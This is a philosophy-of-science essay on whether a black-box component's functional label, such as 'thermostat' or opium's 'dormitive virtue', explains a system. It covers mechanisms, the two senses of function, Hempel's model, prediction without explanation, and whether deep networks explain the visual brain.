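# Whether naming the function of a black-box component explains a system

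## Black boxes, functions and mechanisms

People often account for a system by naming what one of its parts does, without knowing what is inside that part. Suppose a house stays at 20 degrees all winter and has a sealed box labelled "thermostat" on the hall wall. A visitor who asks why the house never gets cold will probably be told that it has a thermostat. Philosophers of science have argued since at least the 1960s about how much such an answer explains. The question has come up again for researchers who name the parts of artificial neural networks, whose insides can be inspected but are hard to understand.

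A stranger to a house learns a fair amount from seeing a box labelled "thermostat". *Thermostats*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE, describes a thermostat as a device that measures the temperature of a space and switches heating or cooling on and off to keep it within a set range. So the stranger can expect the box to respond to warmth and to have some connection to the boiler. If the house is cold, the stranger knows to start by checking the box, the boiler, or whatever connects them. The label also rules out some other ways for the house to stay at 20 degrees, such as a timer that happens to suit the weather, or an occupant who gets up at night to light the stove.

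Calling a component a thermostat leaves open what is inside it. It may contain a strip of two bonded metals, such as brass and invar. Brass expands faster, so as the room warms the strip bends toward the invar side until it breaks an electrical contact and the heater stops. When the room cools, the strip straightens and the contact closes again. Or the box may contain a temperature sensor and a microcontroller that compares the reading with a stored number and drives a relay. The label also doesn't specify the rule of operation. The simplest thermostats are either on or off, while others reduce the heat gradually as the room nears the target. The mechanism can matter to the user, because the electronic version needs its own power supply and a bimetal strip doesn't. Two thermostats that behave alike all winter could therefore behave differently when a battery dies.

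*Technical Functions as Dispositions* points out that engineers need to know both how an overall function divides into sub-functions and what kind of physical structure carries out a given function. A person can know a lot about the first and almost nothing about the second.

### The basic terms

A *black box* is a system or part whose inputs and outputs someone knows but whose inner workings they don't. The term comes from electrical engineering, where it sometimes referred to a physical box. For example, when a secret, sealed bomb-sight malfunctioned, someone had to decide without opening it whether it was worth sending back for repair. The same system can be a black box to one person but not to another, so a thermostat may be a black box to its user but not to the firm that made it.

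Good data about a system's inputs and outputs need not reveal what is inside it. *Gears vs Behavior*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical competition to predict the motion of a wheel on one side of a gearbox from the motion of a crank on the other. With hundreds of thousands of measurements, the winning algorithm predicts very accurately. But a box with three gears can turn the wheel in exactly the same way as a box with five, and nothing in the algorithm distinguishes them.

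A *functional label* names a part by what it does, without describing how it does it. "Thermostat", "memory" and "filter" are functional labels. A serial number is not, because nobody could work out from it what to expect of the part. Functional labels can be false. For example, a box labelled "thermostat" might be an empty case that nobody ever wired up.

The *explanandum* is the thing to be explained, and one heating system can have several. Someone may want to know why the house holds a steady temperature, why the boiler fired at six this morning, or why the temperature is 20 rather than 18 (someone set the dial to 20). A good answer to one question can be useless for another, and a fair part of the disagreement about labels arises because people have different explananda in mind.

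A *disposition* is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Sugar is soluble even if it never gets wet, and in July the thermostat is still disposed to switch on the heating if the room gets cold. Ascribing a disposition therefore goes beyond reporting what has happened so far. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, describes a set of dispositions counterfactually, as a set of responses to possible as well as actual inputs and conditions. Anyone ascribing a disposition must state or at least assume the conditions. In Millikan's example, a washing machine does what its circuit diagram shows only if it stands upright on a fairly level floor under ordinary gravity, takes in current at about 110 volts, and contains clothes that have not been soaked in wet tar.

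An *intervention* sets one variable from outside and leaves the rest of the causal structure alone, so an observer can see what changes as a result. The visitor might suspect that the boiler runs on a timer and that the box only clicks when the room gets cold. Watching may not settle it, because on most nights the cold and the timer's schedule coincide. Holding an ice pack against the box on a warm afternoon is a better test. If the boiler fires, the box makes a difference to the heating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes a common view of causation, among several rivals, on which one component causes another if, roughly, one could change the second by intervening on the first. The ice pack would work equally well on a bimetal strip and on a chip, so the visitor still cannot say which is inside the box.

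*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. In the older kind of thermostat, the entities are the strip, the contact, the wires and the heater, and the activities are bending, closing, conducting and heating. Organisation matters too, because the same strip lying loose at the bottom of the box would bend just as much but would not regulate the temperature.

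Their worked example is the sodium channel, a protein in the membrane of a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is negatively charged relative to the outside. When a change in voltage spreads along the membrane, it repels positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped stretch of the protein. The corkscrew rotates and a pore opens. Other stretches of the protein, bent like hairpins, move into the pore, and their pattern of charges lets sodium through in preference to other ions. Sodium flows in and the inside of the cell turns positive. A biologist who knew only that the channel "gates" sodium would have a label for its function but none of these steps. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a request for a mechanism as a request to fill in at least some of the detail between cause and effect.

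Machamer and his colleagues confined their account to neurobiology and molecular biology and did not claim that every explanation describes a mechanism. Later writers have loosened their definition of a mechanism, and a widely adopted minimal version drops the word "regular", so that something that works only once can count. Machamer and his colleagues also observe that molecular biologists seldom describe mechanisms below the level of molecules and chemical bonds. Similarly, a heating engineer can accept that brass expands faster than invar without asking why. Even a good description of a mechanism therefore contains parts that its users know only by what they do, and if containing a black box were enough to disqualify an explanation, very few explanations would remain.

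### Two senses of "function"

In ordinary speech, saying what a part does means giving its function. But the word "function" has two meanings, and a label can easily leave it unclear which one is meant.

In one sense, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole. The best-known account of this sense is the philosopher Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975). For example, single-celled protozoans in fresh water constantly take in water by osmosis, and a small structure called the contractile vacuole expels it. Citing what the vacuole does helps explain how the organism avoids bursting. Cummins generalized this pattern into functional analysis, a style of explanation that breaks a capacity down into simpler ones.

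A component's function in this sense depends on which capacity of the system someone has chosen to explain. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function when the capacity to be explained is the body's delivery of oxygen. But Cummins points out that any effect contributes to something in the larger system, and the thumping keeps the circulatory system from being entirely quiet. Similarly, Millikan's washing machine cleans clothes but also rattles the dishes in the cupboard and warms the room. The machine's physical makeup doesn't determine which of these effects someone ought to analyse.

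In the other sense, a part's function is the effect for which selection, a designer or a training process put or kept it there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) traces a general version to the philosopher Larry Wright: the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Millikan's version, the "proper function", applies to things that come from a line of copies. Very roughly, an item's proper functions are the effects of its ancestors that helped the line keep being copied.

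A broken component can have a function in the design sense but not in the contribution sense. Suppose the contact in the thermostat has corroded and no longer closes. In the design sense, the box still has the function of regulating temperature but fails to perform it, just as a deaf ear still has hearing as its proper function. In the contribution sense, regulating temperature is not the box's function at present, because the box regulates nothing. Cummins accepts this consequence. On his account, a heart with a hole in it that cannot circulate enough blood to sustain life does not malfunction; it lacks that function. Many philosophers count this against the account, though it is not a problem in cases where nobody would expect malfunction anyway. In an example of Millikan's, clouds contribute rain to the water cycle, and a cloud that passes over without raining has not malfunctioned.

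A feature can also contribute to what a system can do without having been designed for that purpose. If the owner has learned to listen for the thermostat's click, the click helps the household check that the boiler is about to fire, even if no designer intended it to.

Cummins and Millikan do disagree about whether a biological function helps to explain why the part exists. Cummins says it does not. Contractile vacuoles also occur in marine protozoans, which have the opposite problem with water, and in his view an organism has a vacuole because of its inherited genetic plan, whatever the vacuole does there. Millikan replies that nothing has a single cause. If a trait spread because of what it did, then it helped at least some ancestors to survive or reproduce, so it is part of the reason that their descendants, and the trait in them, exist. This seems right, though Millikan adds that it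 does not affect Cummins's main purpose, which was to explain how organisms work, not how they came to have their parts. Several philosophers now hold that biology needs both notions of function.

The selected sense of function is harder to apply to parts that an individual acquires during its lifetime, such as concepts that no ancestor had or antibodies to new infections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleology describes attempts to cover such cases, including Justin Garson's proposal that differential retention within a lifetime can play the role that differential reproduction plays in evolution. A similar extension would cover a part of a neural network if training kept it because of what it did.

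Holding ice against the box can give evidence of what it contributes to the heating tonight, while an installer's invoice or the manufacturer's drawings could help show what it is for.

### Three claims about what a label explains

Suppose that the label is true, and in both senses. "The label explains it" can still mean at least three things.

The claim that naming a function explains a system can mean that the label explains the behaviour of the part itself. For example, someone might say that a box switched the boiler on when the hall got cold because it is a thermostat. This answer may be circular, since the behaviour being explained is an exercise of the same disposition for which the box is called a thermostat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mechanisms gives the parallel case of a powder with a "hallucinogenic virtue", a phrase that redescribes the powder's capacity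 to cause hallucinations. Someone could defend the thermostat answer by pointing out that it rules out a short circuit or a child playing with the switch.

A different claim is that the label explains the behaviour of the whole system. A house stays at 20 degrees because a boiler replaces the heat that leaks through the walls, and a thermostat starts and stops the boiler according to the temperature. The label "thermostat" identifies the job of one part in an explanation that also includes the jobs of other parts. Cummins defends this claim when he argues that identifying a part's function helps to explain the capacities of the system containing it.

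It is easy to slide from one of these claims to the other, because a single word can tell us about the inside of a system without explaining the component it names. Someone who knew only that fuel goes into a house and steady warmth comes out would learn something about the inside of the house from "there is a thermostat in the hall". Someone asking about the thermostat itself would learn only its inputs and outputs. *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) reports that the philosophers who put mechanisms at the centre of explanation generally judge models that give only inputs and outputs unexplanatory, since they treat the system as an opaque black box. This objection applies to the label "thermostat" but does not automatically extend to the account of the house. A successful account of the house also leaves the thermostat's workings unexplained,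 since the ice-pack test may show beyond doubt that the thermostat controls the heating without showing how it tells warm from cold.

The remaining, more modest claim is that the label only marks where an explanation will go. Someone who uses it this way admits that the explanation is missing and says where to look for it. Machamer and colleagues find a use for such black boxes in what they call a mechanism sketch, an incomplete description whose gaps show what work remains. A marker can be useful in this way before anything is explained, but it can also be in the wrong place. If every radiator in the house has its own heat-sensitive valve, the valves together may be keeping the rooms at 20 degrees, in which case opening the box in the hall won't show how the temperature is controlled.

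## Describing, predicting and explaining a system's behaviour

Someone who knows that the box in the hall is a thermostat can predict fairly well when the boiler will fire, but may not be able to explain why it fires. The leading philosophical theory of explanation in the mid-twentieth century more or less supported the inference from prediction to explanation. Most philosophers later gave up that theory, and their reasons bear on how much a functional label can explain.

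Describing a system's behaviour means saying what the system does. Predicting it means saying what the system will do or, more generally, what we will find. This broader definition follows Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), which counts a claim about evidence that nobody has yet examined as a prediction, however old the evidence is. Explaining the behaviour means saying why or how the system does what it does.

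Gunners in Galileo's time could describe and predict the flight of a cannonball without being able to explain it. Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), retells a passage in which one of Galileo's characters has learned from gunners that a cannon shoots farthest when it points up at 45 degrees. The gunners knew this from experience, whereas Galileo derived it from laws of motion. In modern notation, a ball that leaves the gun at speed *v* and angle *θ* over level ground lands at a distance of *v*² sin 2*θ* / *g*, ignoring air resistance, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. This distance is greatest at 45 degrees, and it is the same for angles equally far above and below 45, such as 50 and 40. Galileo pointed out that perhaps nobody had ever observed this symmetry.

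### Explanation as derivation from laws

Hempel's theory of explanation generalises what Galileo did. Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) holds that to explain something is to derive it from general laws together with particular facts. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model; "nomological" comes from the Greek word for law.

In their opening example, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury briefly drops before it rises. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and the mercury has more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass. The explanation contains statements of particular conditions, C₁ to Cₖ (the tube is glass, it is partly full of mercury, it is in hot water), and general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ (how glass and mercury expand, how poorly glass conducts heat). Together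 these entail E, the statement that the mercury drops and then rises.

The model has four requirements. E must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need at least one law, the premises must be testable by observation or experiment, and they must be true. One can also explain a law by deriving it from wider laws. For example, physicists can derive Galileo's law of falling bodies from Newton's laws and the mass and radius of the earth.

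Hempel and Oppenheim argue that explanation and prediction have the same structure. Deriving an event from premises explains it if it has already happened and predicts it if it has not. They conclude that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone with the same information could have used it beforehand to predict the event. "The car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed" does not meet this demanding standard, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

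On Hempel's model, a functional label can explain a good deal. Suppose a box labelled "thermostat" fires the boiler whenever the hall falls below 20 degrees. Anyone who knows this, and knows that the hall was at 19 degrees at six this morning, can derive that the boiler fired. This derivation explains the firing only if the generalisation about the box is a law. Hempel distinguishes laws from accidental truths, such as "All pears in this basket are sweet", partly by whether they support claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. The pear statement gives no reason to think that another pear would have been sweet if someone had put it in the basket. The thermostat generalisation does support the claim that the boiler would have fired at noon if the hall had fallen below 20 degrees then, but only while the wiring and the battery last. If this limited support is enough to make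 the generalisation a law, the label "thermostat" provides most of an explanation even when no one knows what is in the box.

### Prediction without explanation

Hempel later split the symmetry of explanation and prediction into two claims: that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. He defended the first claim but left the second open, which was probably wise because the second has many apparent counterexamples.

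The best known comes from the spectrum of hydrogen. In 1885 the Swiss mathematician Johann Balmer looked for a pattern in the four visible wavelengths of light that he knew hydrogen to emit. He found that they were very close to 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 of a single number, 3645.6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If one writes 4/3 as 16/12 and 9/8 as 36/32, the numerators are the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each denominator is smaller than its numerator by 4. So the wavelength *λ* is

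*λ* = 3645.6 × *m*² / (*m*² − 4), for *m* = 3, 4, 5, 6.

For *m* = 3, Balmer's formula gives 3645.6 × 9/5 = 6562.08 ångströms, and the measured value was 6562.10. For *m* = 7 it gives 3969.65, but Balmer knew of no such line. A colleague then told him that other observers had measured several more hydrogen lines, including one at about 3969.

The formula therefore predicted something new very accurately, but it doesn't explain why hydrogen emits these wavelengths or why the number 4 appears. The reason remained a mystery until 1913, when the physicist Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies (Thomsen, 2008, *The Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*). The atom emits light when its electron drops from a higher energy level to a lower one. The 4 is 2 squared, because all the lines in Balmer's series come from drops to the second-lowest level.

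People predicted the tides long before Newton explained them by the moon's gravity. The philosopher Wesley Salmon points out that mariners knew the tides vary with the position and phase of the moon but knew of no causal connection. Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, goes further and says that Newton's explanation did not improve the predictions at all, because people went on using tables. He needs only the weaker claim that the tables worked for people who could not explain the tides.

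Salmon supposes, for the sake of argument, that it is a law that a storm follows every sharp drop in the reading of a working barometer. Someone could then derive tonight's storm from this afternoon's reading, as the deductive-nomological model requires. The reading is a reason to believe that a storm will come, but it does not explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both. Intervening on the barometer would show that the reading does not cause the storm, since pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain.

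Hempel considered a similar case, the small white spots inside the cheeks that precede the other symptoms of measles. He accepted that people would be reluctant to explain a patient's fever by the spots. But he suggested that the reason might just be doubt that it is a law that the other symptoms follow the spots, because a small local dose of the virus might produce the spots without the full disease. A defender could say something similar about barometers.

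This reply does not help with the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example, which Salmon also discusses. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. Given the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, anyone can derive either length from the other. The pole's height explains the shadow's length, but hardly anyone would say that the shadow's length explains the pole's height. Both derivations use the same law, so doubts about whether it is really a law cannot account for the difference. The obvious candidate explanation is that the pole causes the shadow.

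### Explanation without prediction

The claim that every explanation could have served as a prediction is harder to refute. One of Cummins's counterexamples is a falling leaf. Nobody can predict its swirling path, but he thinks we can explain it, and that nobody seriously regards falling leaves as one of nature's great mysteries. He notes that the philosopher Nancy Cartwright denies that we can explain the path, but objects that her arguments show only that we cannot predict it.

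The leaf may not be a clear case of explanation without prediction. Hempel discusses an ink stain left on a rug after someone knocked a table. Elementary laws about fluids may explain why the ink ran out of the bottle. No known law would yield the stain's exact size and shape, but nobody would say that the knock explains them. The same reasoning could apply to the leaf. Mechanics can explain why leaves flutter instead of dropping straight down, and anyone could have predicted that this leaf would flutter. Its exact path was unpredictable, but perhaps nobody has explained that either.

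Cummins also mentions someone who knows a machine's full table of operation but not its starting state. The machine could be, for example, a box with a lamp, two buttons and four internal states.

| State | Lamp | Next state after button A | Next state after button B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the lamp is off. An engineer with this table can explain everything the box can do, but cannot predict whether button A will light the lamp, because it will do so from states 1 and 3 but not from state 2. Experiments cannot always reveal the starting state either. Button A sends states 1 and 3 to the same state, and button B does the same with states 1 and 2, so if the box began in state 1, the first press makes it impossible to establish that. The mathematician Edward Moore proved that such machines exist even when, as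 here, each pair of states can be told apart by some test. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares his result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics.

Hempel replies to such cases that his claim is conditional, so it requires only that the engineer could have used the table to make the prediction if he had known the starting state. Hempel also allows that the event itself may be the only evidence for part of its explanation. Astronomers explain dark lines in a star's spectrum by the elements in its atmosphere, and those lines may be their only evidence that the elements are there. This is not circular, because the astronomers are not trying to prove that the lines exist. The reply seems sound to me for the box, where someone could open it and look anyway.

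Chance events are a more serious difficulty. A radon atom has an even chance of decaying within 3.82 days, so its chance of decaying in any given minute is about 1 in 8,000. If the laws of decay are irreducibly statistical, nothing anyone could have learned beforehand would have made its decay in a particular minute likely. Hempel concluded that an account on which an event was improbable does not explain it. In *The Fourth Decade (1978–87)*, Salmon sides with the philosopher Peter Railton, who accepts such an account as an explanation if it shows how the event fits the laws that govern it. On Railton's view, someone can explain an event without showing that anyone should have expected it.

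### Cummins on laws as effects

Cummins has a more general objection to the deductive-nomological model, which does not depend on finding odd cases. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Sciences such as psychology and geology study special kinds of system, and their laws hold only because of how those systems are built and organised.
2. A law of this sort describes an effect, which is a regular pattern in the behaviour of that kind of system.
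3. An effect is something that needs explaining.
4. So citing the law does not explain the behaviour that falls under it, but only describes that behaviour in more general terms.

Psychologists call most of their laws effects. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a speaking mouth tend to hear the consonant that the mouth appears to be making. Cummins thinks that citing the McGurk effect doesn't explain why a listener heard that consonant, because the effect is the very thing the listener experienced. He compares such answers to the "dormitive virtue" by which Molière's doctors explained why opium puts people to sleep. An explanation would have to describe how the system is made and organised, as an engineer would for an internal combustion engine. He makes an exception for the fundamental laws of physics, which don't hold because of any special organisation, and thinks that at that level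 we can only say how things are.

He also thinks the opposite view is tempting because scientists often say that a hypothesis "accounts for" their data when they mean that the data confirm it. The hydrogen lines confirm Balmer's formula, but the formula does not explain them.

A defender of laws can reply that a law may need explaining and still help to explain something else. Hempel and Oppenheim give the example of an oar that looks bent where it enters the water. The law of refraction, together with the fact that half the oar is under water, explains why it looks bent. The law itself needs explaining, and the wave theory of light explains it, but a puzzled rower has still learned that the light bends, not the oar. Craver, however, points out in *When mechanistic models explain* that someone can use the law of refraction without understanding why light bends.

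Both points seem right, because they are about explaining different things. Citing a law can help to explain a single case by identifying which conditions mattered, but it does not explain why the law holds or how the system works. Even for a single case, it may explain less than it appears to. In another of Bromberger's examples, someone asks why a particular live oak keeps its leaves in winter and is told that all live oaks do. Bromberger regards this as a rejection of the question, since the person had assumed that this tree was unusual.

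The other defence is to find a criterion that separates explanatory laws from generalisations like Balmer's formula. Cummins reports wide agreement that nobody has succeeded, and suspects that no such difference exists.

Craver gives a practical reason to care about the distinction. A *phenomenal model*, such as Balmer's formula, reproduces a system's input-output behaviour but leaves out what is inside. It can answer some questions about what would happen if things were different, but an explanation can answer more, because it also shows when the pattern would change or break down. Balmer could only wonder whether his formula would extend to other elements. For a nucleus with twice the charge and a single electron, Bohr's theory predicts wavelengths about a quarter as long.

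Craver also cites experiments by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end farthest from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so the trap was on top and could not catch anything, they kept using the same rule. If Povinelli's interpretation is right, they had learned which actions produced peanuts without understanding what the trap did.

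### Prediction as a test of explanations

Most philosophers had abandoned the symmetry of explanation and prediction by the late 1960s. Douglas does not want to revive it, but she thinks they went too far when they left prediction out of their theories of explanation altogether. In her view, an explanation need not have been able to predict the event it explains, but a scientific explanation should help people think of new predictions that they can use to test it.

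Her reason is partly that feeling one understands something is poor evidence that one does. She cites the philosopher J. D. Trout, who argues that the feeling can come from overconfidence and hindsight. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots gives a cause and is satisfying, but it yields no successful predictions. Newtonian mechanics, by contrast, predicted the paths of the planets. Uranus's deviation from its predicted path pointed to another planet, Neptune, while Mercury's showed that the laws needed changing.

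New predictions also guard against fudging, since a theorist who already has the data can adjust an account to fit them. In *State of the field*, Magnus and Douglas (2013) accept that scientists could in principle guard against fudging in other ways, but argue that in practice they can rarely do so with confidence.

Predictions can also help decide between rival explanations. Cummins imagines two machines that multiply, one by the method children learn at school and the other by repeated addition. They give the same products, but the adding machine takes about twice as long to work out 24 × *N* as 12 × *N*. If a given machine works by repeated addition, it should show this pattern, so timing it could rule out that explanation. Finding the pattern would not quite prove the explanation, because a machine could calculate delays to imitate an adder.

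However, a description can make successful new predictions without being an explanation. Balmer's formula predicted a line he didn't know about, so he couldn't have adjusted the formula to fit it, yet the formula did not explain the spectrum. Douglas's requirement therefore works better as a way to rule out bad explanations than as an account of what explaining is.

### Networks that predict activity in the visual brain

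Neuroscientists and philosophers are now having a version of this argument about deep neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple artificial units whose connections change during training. Some researchers use these networks as models of the ventral visual system, a series of brain areas involved in recognising objects. They use linear regression to relate the activity of the network's units to the firing rates of neurons, then predict how the neurons will respond to other images. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, including Craver (2025), cite a 2019 experiment in which a network predicted responses to new images much better than traditional models did. They accept that such predictions succeed and ask what else a network would need in order to explain how the visual system works.

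Supporters say that the networks partly explain the brain because they share some of its organisation. For example, successive layers correspond to successive visual areas. Critics say that the networks only predict. They add that nobody fully understands how the networks work, so using them to explain the brain means explaining one thing we do not understand with another.

The complaint about understanding is not decisive. Some philosophers hold that a model can explain even if people understand it only minimally, and Colaço and colleagues point out that what scientists find intelligible changes as they get used to new ideas. They also think the question "Do deep networks explain vision?" is badly posed. A network might help to explain how the brain recognises objects but not how it sees colour, and it might capture the order of the processing stages but not what happens at each one.

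Whether the network explains the brain's behaviour depends more on which of the network's features a modeller attributes to the brain. Nobody claims that a layer has as many units as the corresponding brain area has neurons. A modeller may attribute the order of the layers to the brain but not the training procedure, which may well be biologically implausible. If a modeller attributes only the predicted firing rates to the brain, the network is much like Balmer's formula, which predicts the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines without explaining them.

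Claims about particular features can be tested separately from the predictions. Colaço and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Sexton and Love mapped recorded brain activity onto the layers of a network and tested how this affected the network's ability to categorise images. If the layers matched the visual areas in order, activity from early areas should have worked best in early layers, but even this activity reproduced the network's performance only when they mapped it onto a late layer. This result counts against the ordered match, but the network could still predict firing rates just as accurately without one.

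## When a label only restates what it should explain

The "dormitive virtue" that Cummins mentions comes from the end of Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), where a chorus of doctors examines a hypochondriac for admission to the medical profession. One doctor asks, in comic Latin, why opium makes people sleep. The hypochondriac answers that opium contains a dormitive virtue, "whose nature it is to make the senses drowsy", and the doctors applaud and admit him. "Virtue" is an old word for a power, so his answer is that opium makes people sleep because it has the power to do so.

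Molière was mocking doctors who relied on the obscure vocabulary of medieval philosophy. But many functional labels can produce answers of the same form, which Elanor Taylor, in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, generalises as follows:

F reliably does J because F has a J-ing virtue.

If F is the box in the hall and J is regulating the temperature, the explanation becomes "the box regulates the temperature because it is a temperature regulator." Most philosophers think the candidate's answer fails, but they disagree about why. Taylor sorts their objections into four groups.

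### Objections to the candidate's answer

The oldest objection is that the answer is circular. The English writer Joseph Glanvill made it in 1665, before the play was written, against the claim that fire burns by virtue of its heat, which he called "an empty dry return to the Question". John Locke complained in 1689 that people who explain digestion by a digestive faculty mean only that something able to digest does the digesting. Taylor describes the problem as a lack of distance. Nothing explains itself, so an explanation must cite a different fact from the one it explains. If opium's dormitive virtue is just the pattern of people taking opium and falling asleep, then citing it only restates the pattern.

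The candidate could reply that a virtue is more than a pattern, because opium has its virtue even while it sits in the bottle, and the virtue produces the pattern. This avoids the circle, but other critics then object that the virtue is mysterious, since nobody can observe it and the only reason to believe in it is the sleep it is supposed to explain. Early modern writers disparagingly called such things "occult powers". In the twentieth century, Nelson Goodman listed dispositions, along with angels and devils, among the things he would not accept without further explanation.

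These two objections put the candidate in a dilemma. If opium's having the virtue is the same fact as its reliably bringing sleep, his answer is circular. If it is a different fact, he has to say what the virtue is, and he can only say that it is the thing in opium that brings sleep.

The second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because scientists often believe in things they know only by their effects. Astronomers inferred Neptune from the path of Uranus, but they could also work out where to look for it. The candidate's virtue, by contrast, has no effect other than the one he introduced it to explain, so there is nothing else to check. The French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, Molière's contemporary, saw how easily such powers multiply. Because fire heats, dries, hardens and softens things, philosophers give it a separate power for each effect.

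Other objections concern causes. Jennifer McKitrick compares the candidate's answer unfavourably with the modern explanation of how opium causes sleep. Opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which resemble peptides the body makes, and these alkaloids cause sleep by binding to opiate receptors in the brain. Some philosophers think that, given a physical account like this, the dormitive virtue plays no part in causing sleep.

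Taylor finds this line of thought in a 1982 paper by Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson. They argue that every disposition has a *causal basis*, meaning a property that, together with the right trigger, is enough to cause the response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out their argument as it applies to a world where earlier conditions determine everything that happens. In such a world, an object that is knocked is bound either to break or not to break, and it isn't fragile if it is bound not to. If it is bound to break, some condition must have been enough to cause the breaking, so its fragility has a causal basis. But if the basis and the knock are enough to cause the breaking, it is hard to see what the fragility adds.

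David Armstrong avoids this problem by treating the disposition and its basis as the same property, so the two do not compete as causes. On his view, fragility is a certain molecular structure, and someone who mentions the glass's fragility has mentioned the cause of the breaking without describing it. Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober suggest another possibility, that a disposition might cause its effects without explaining them.

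Neither suggestion answers Michael Strevens, who objects that the candidate's answer contains too little causal detail. But on his theory, an explanation should still leave out whatever makes no difference to whether the thing happens. According to The Montreal Review's *Depth*, a summary of his book, collisions between molecules make no difference to whether a gas obeys Boyle's law (at a fixed temperature, halving the volume doubles the pressure). Physicists can therefore ignore the collisions when they explain the law. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Depth*, a review of the book, describes how he starts from an accurate causal model of an event and makes it more abstract, as long as it still represents part of the process that produced the event. It is hard to find any part of the process in "opium has a dormitive virtue", since the phrase would apply equally well to a drug that acted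 on the brain and to one that exhausted the muscles.

The remaining objection is that a power to bring sleep is too specific to be one of nature's basic powers. Some historians attribute this view to Isaac Newton, who accepted some basic powers. He wrote in the *Opticks* that giving each kind of thing its own hidden quality tells us nothing, but that deriving two or three general principles of motion from what we observe would be a great step. Taylor considers this the least central objection, because it counts against the dormitive virtue but not against every answer of the same form. This limit may also be a strength, since a good objection to the dormitive virtue should probably not rule out everything physicists say about electric charge.

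### What the candidate gets right

The candidate does at least attribute the sleep to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings. This could be useful, because doctors in Molière's time often gave opium dissolved in wine, and someone who saw patients doze off after a dose might have suspected the wine, the late hour or the patients' expectations. A chemist who knew that the opium was responsible would know which ingredient to study. In the early 1800s the German pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner isolated a substance from opium that he called the *principium somniferum*, or sleep-bringing principle. He later named it after Morpheus, the god of dreams, and we now call it morphine.

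The examiner asked why opium *makes* people sleep, so he had already assumed that opium was the cause. The candidate's answer would have been reasonable if the examiner had asked which ingredient was responsible.

Taylor gives two examples of such questions, both about particular people rather than opium in general. The first is why Laura fell asleep, and the answer is that she took opium, which has a dormitive virtue. The second is why Laura fell asleep sooner than Sarah, and the answer is that Laura took opium and Sarah did not. Under several theories of causal explanation, the first answer is at least a partial explanation, and the philosopher Barbara Vetter thinks that dispositions can be central to comparisons like the second. Mentioning the dormitive virtue adds information in both cases, because opium is also bitter and brown, and a listener who knew nothing else about it would not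 otherwise know which of its properties mattered.

*Natural Kinds and Dispositions* (Rooij and Schulz, 2021) develops an idea from W. V. Quine that may explain why such labels work better in particular cases. On this analysis, a thing is disposed to respond in some way if it belongs to a natural kind whose members have the causal power to respond that way. Someone who says that the powder in an unmarked jar has a dormitive virtue, or power to cause sleep, is therefore classifying the powder and could easily be wrong. Saying the same of opium only attributes the power, because the listener already knows what kind of substance it is.

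### Dispositions and "if, then" statements

The objection that it is circular to explain opium's effect by its "dormitive virtue" assumes that attributing a disposition to something only says how it would behave. "Opium has a dormitive virtue" would then mean "if someone took opium, they would fall asleep". Sober rejects this assumption. He describes three positions defended in different areas of psychology, each of which denies that a certain disposition exists without questioning the matching "if, then" statement. If someone can consistently accept the statement and deny the disposition, the two do not mean the same thing.

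People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a woman with a large vocabulary would probably do well on a test of number puzzles. Charles Spearman attributed this pattern to a general ability, or general intelligence. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern could arise without one, if each test drew on a large sample of many small, independent abilities. Someone who agrees with Thomson can make the same prediction about the puzzles as Spearman, but will reject as false the claim that she did well because of her general intelligence.

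Sober also rejects the other lesson philosophers often draw from Molière, that a disposition is respectable only once someone has found its physical basis. He thinks the two lessons conflict.

Philosophers have invented purer cases in which the "if, then" statement is true but the thing lacks the disposition, or the statement is false but the thing has it. In C. B. Martin's example, a device attached to a dead electrical wire senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes it live. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, but until then it is dead. David Lewis imagines a man who hates styrofoam and tears up any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. A dish within his earshot would break if someone struck it, but it is not fragile. Conversely, a fragile glass in thick packing material would survive the blow. Alan Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* adds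 that there are familiar cases in which something has a disposition but might not display it when the trigger comes.

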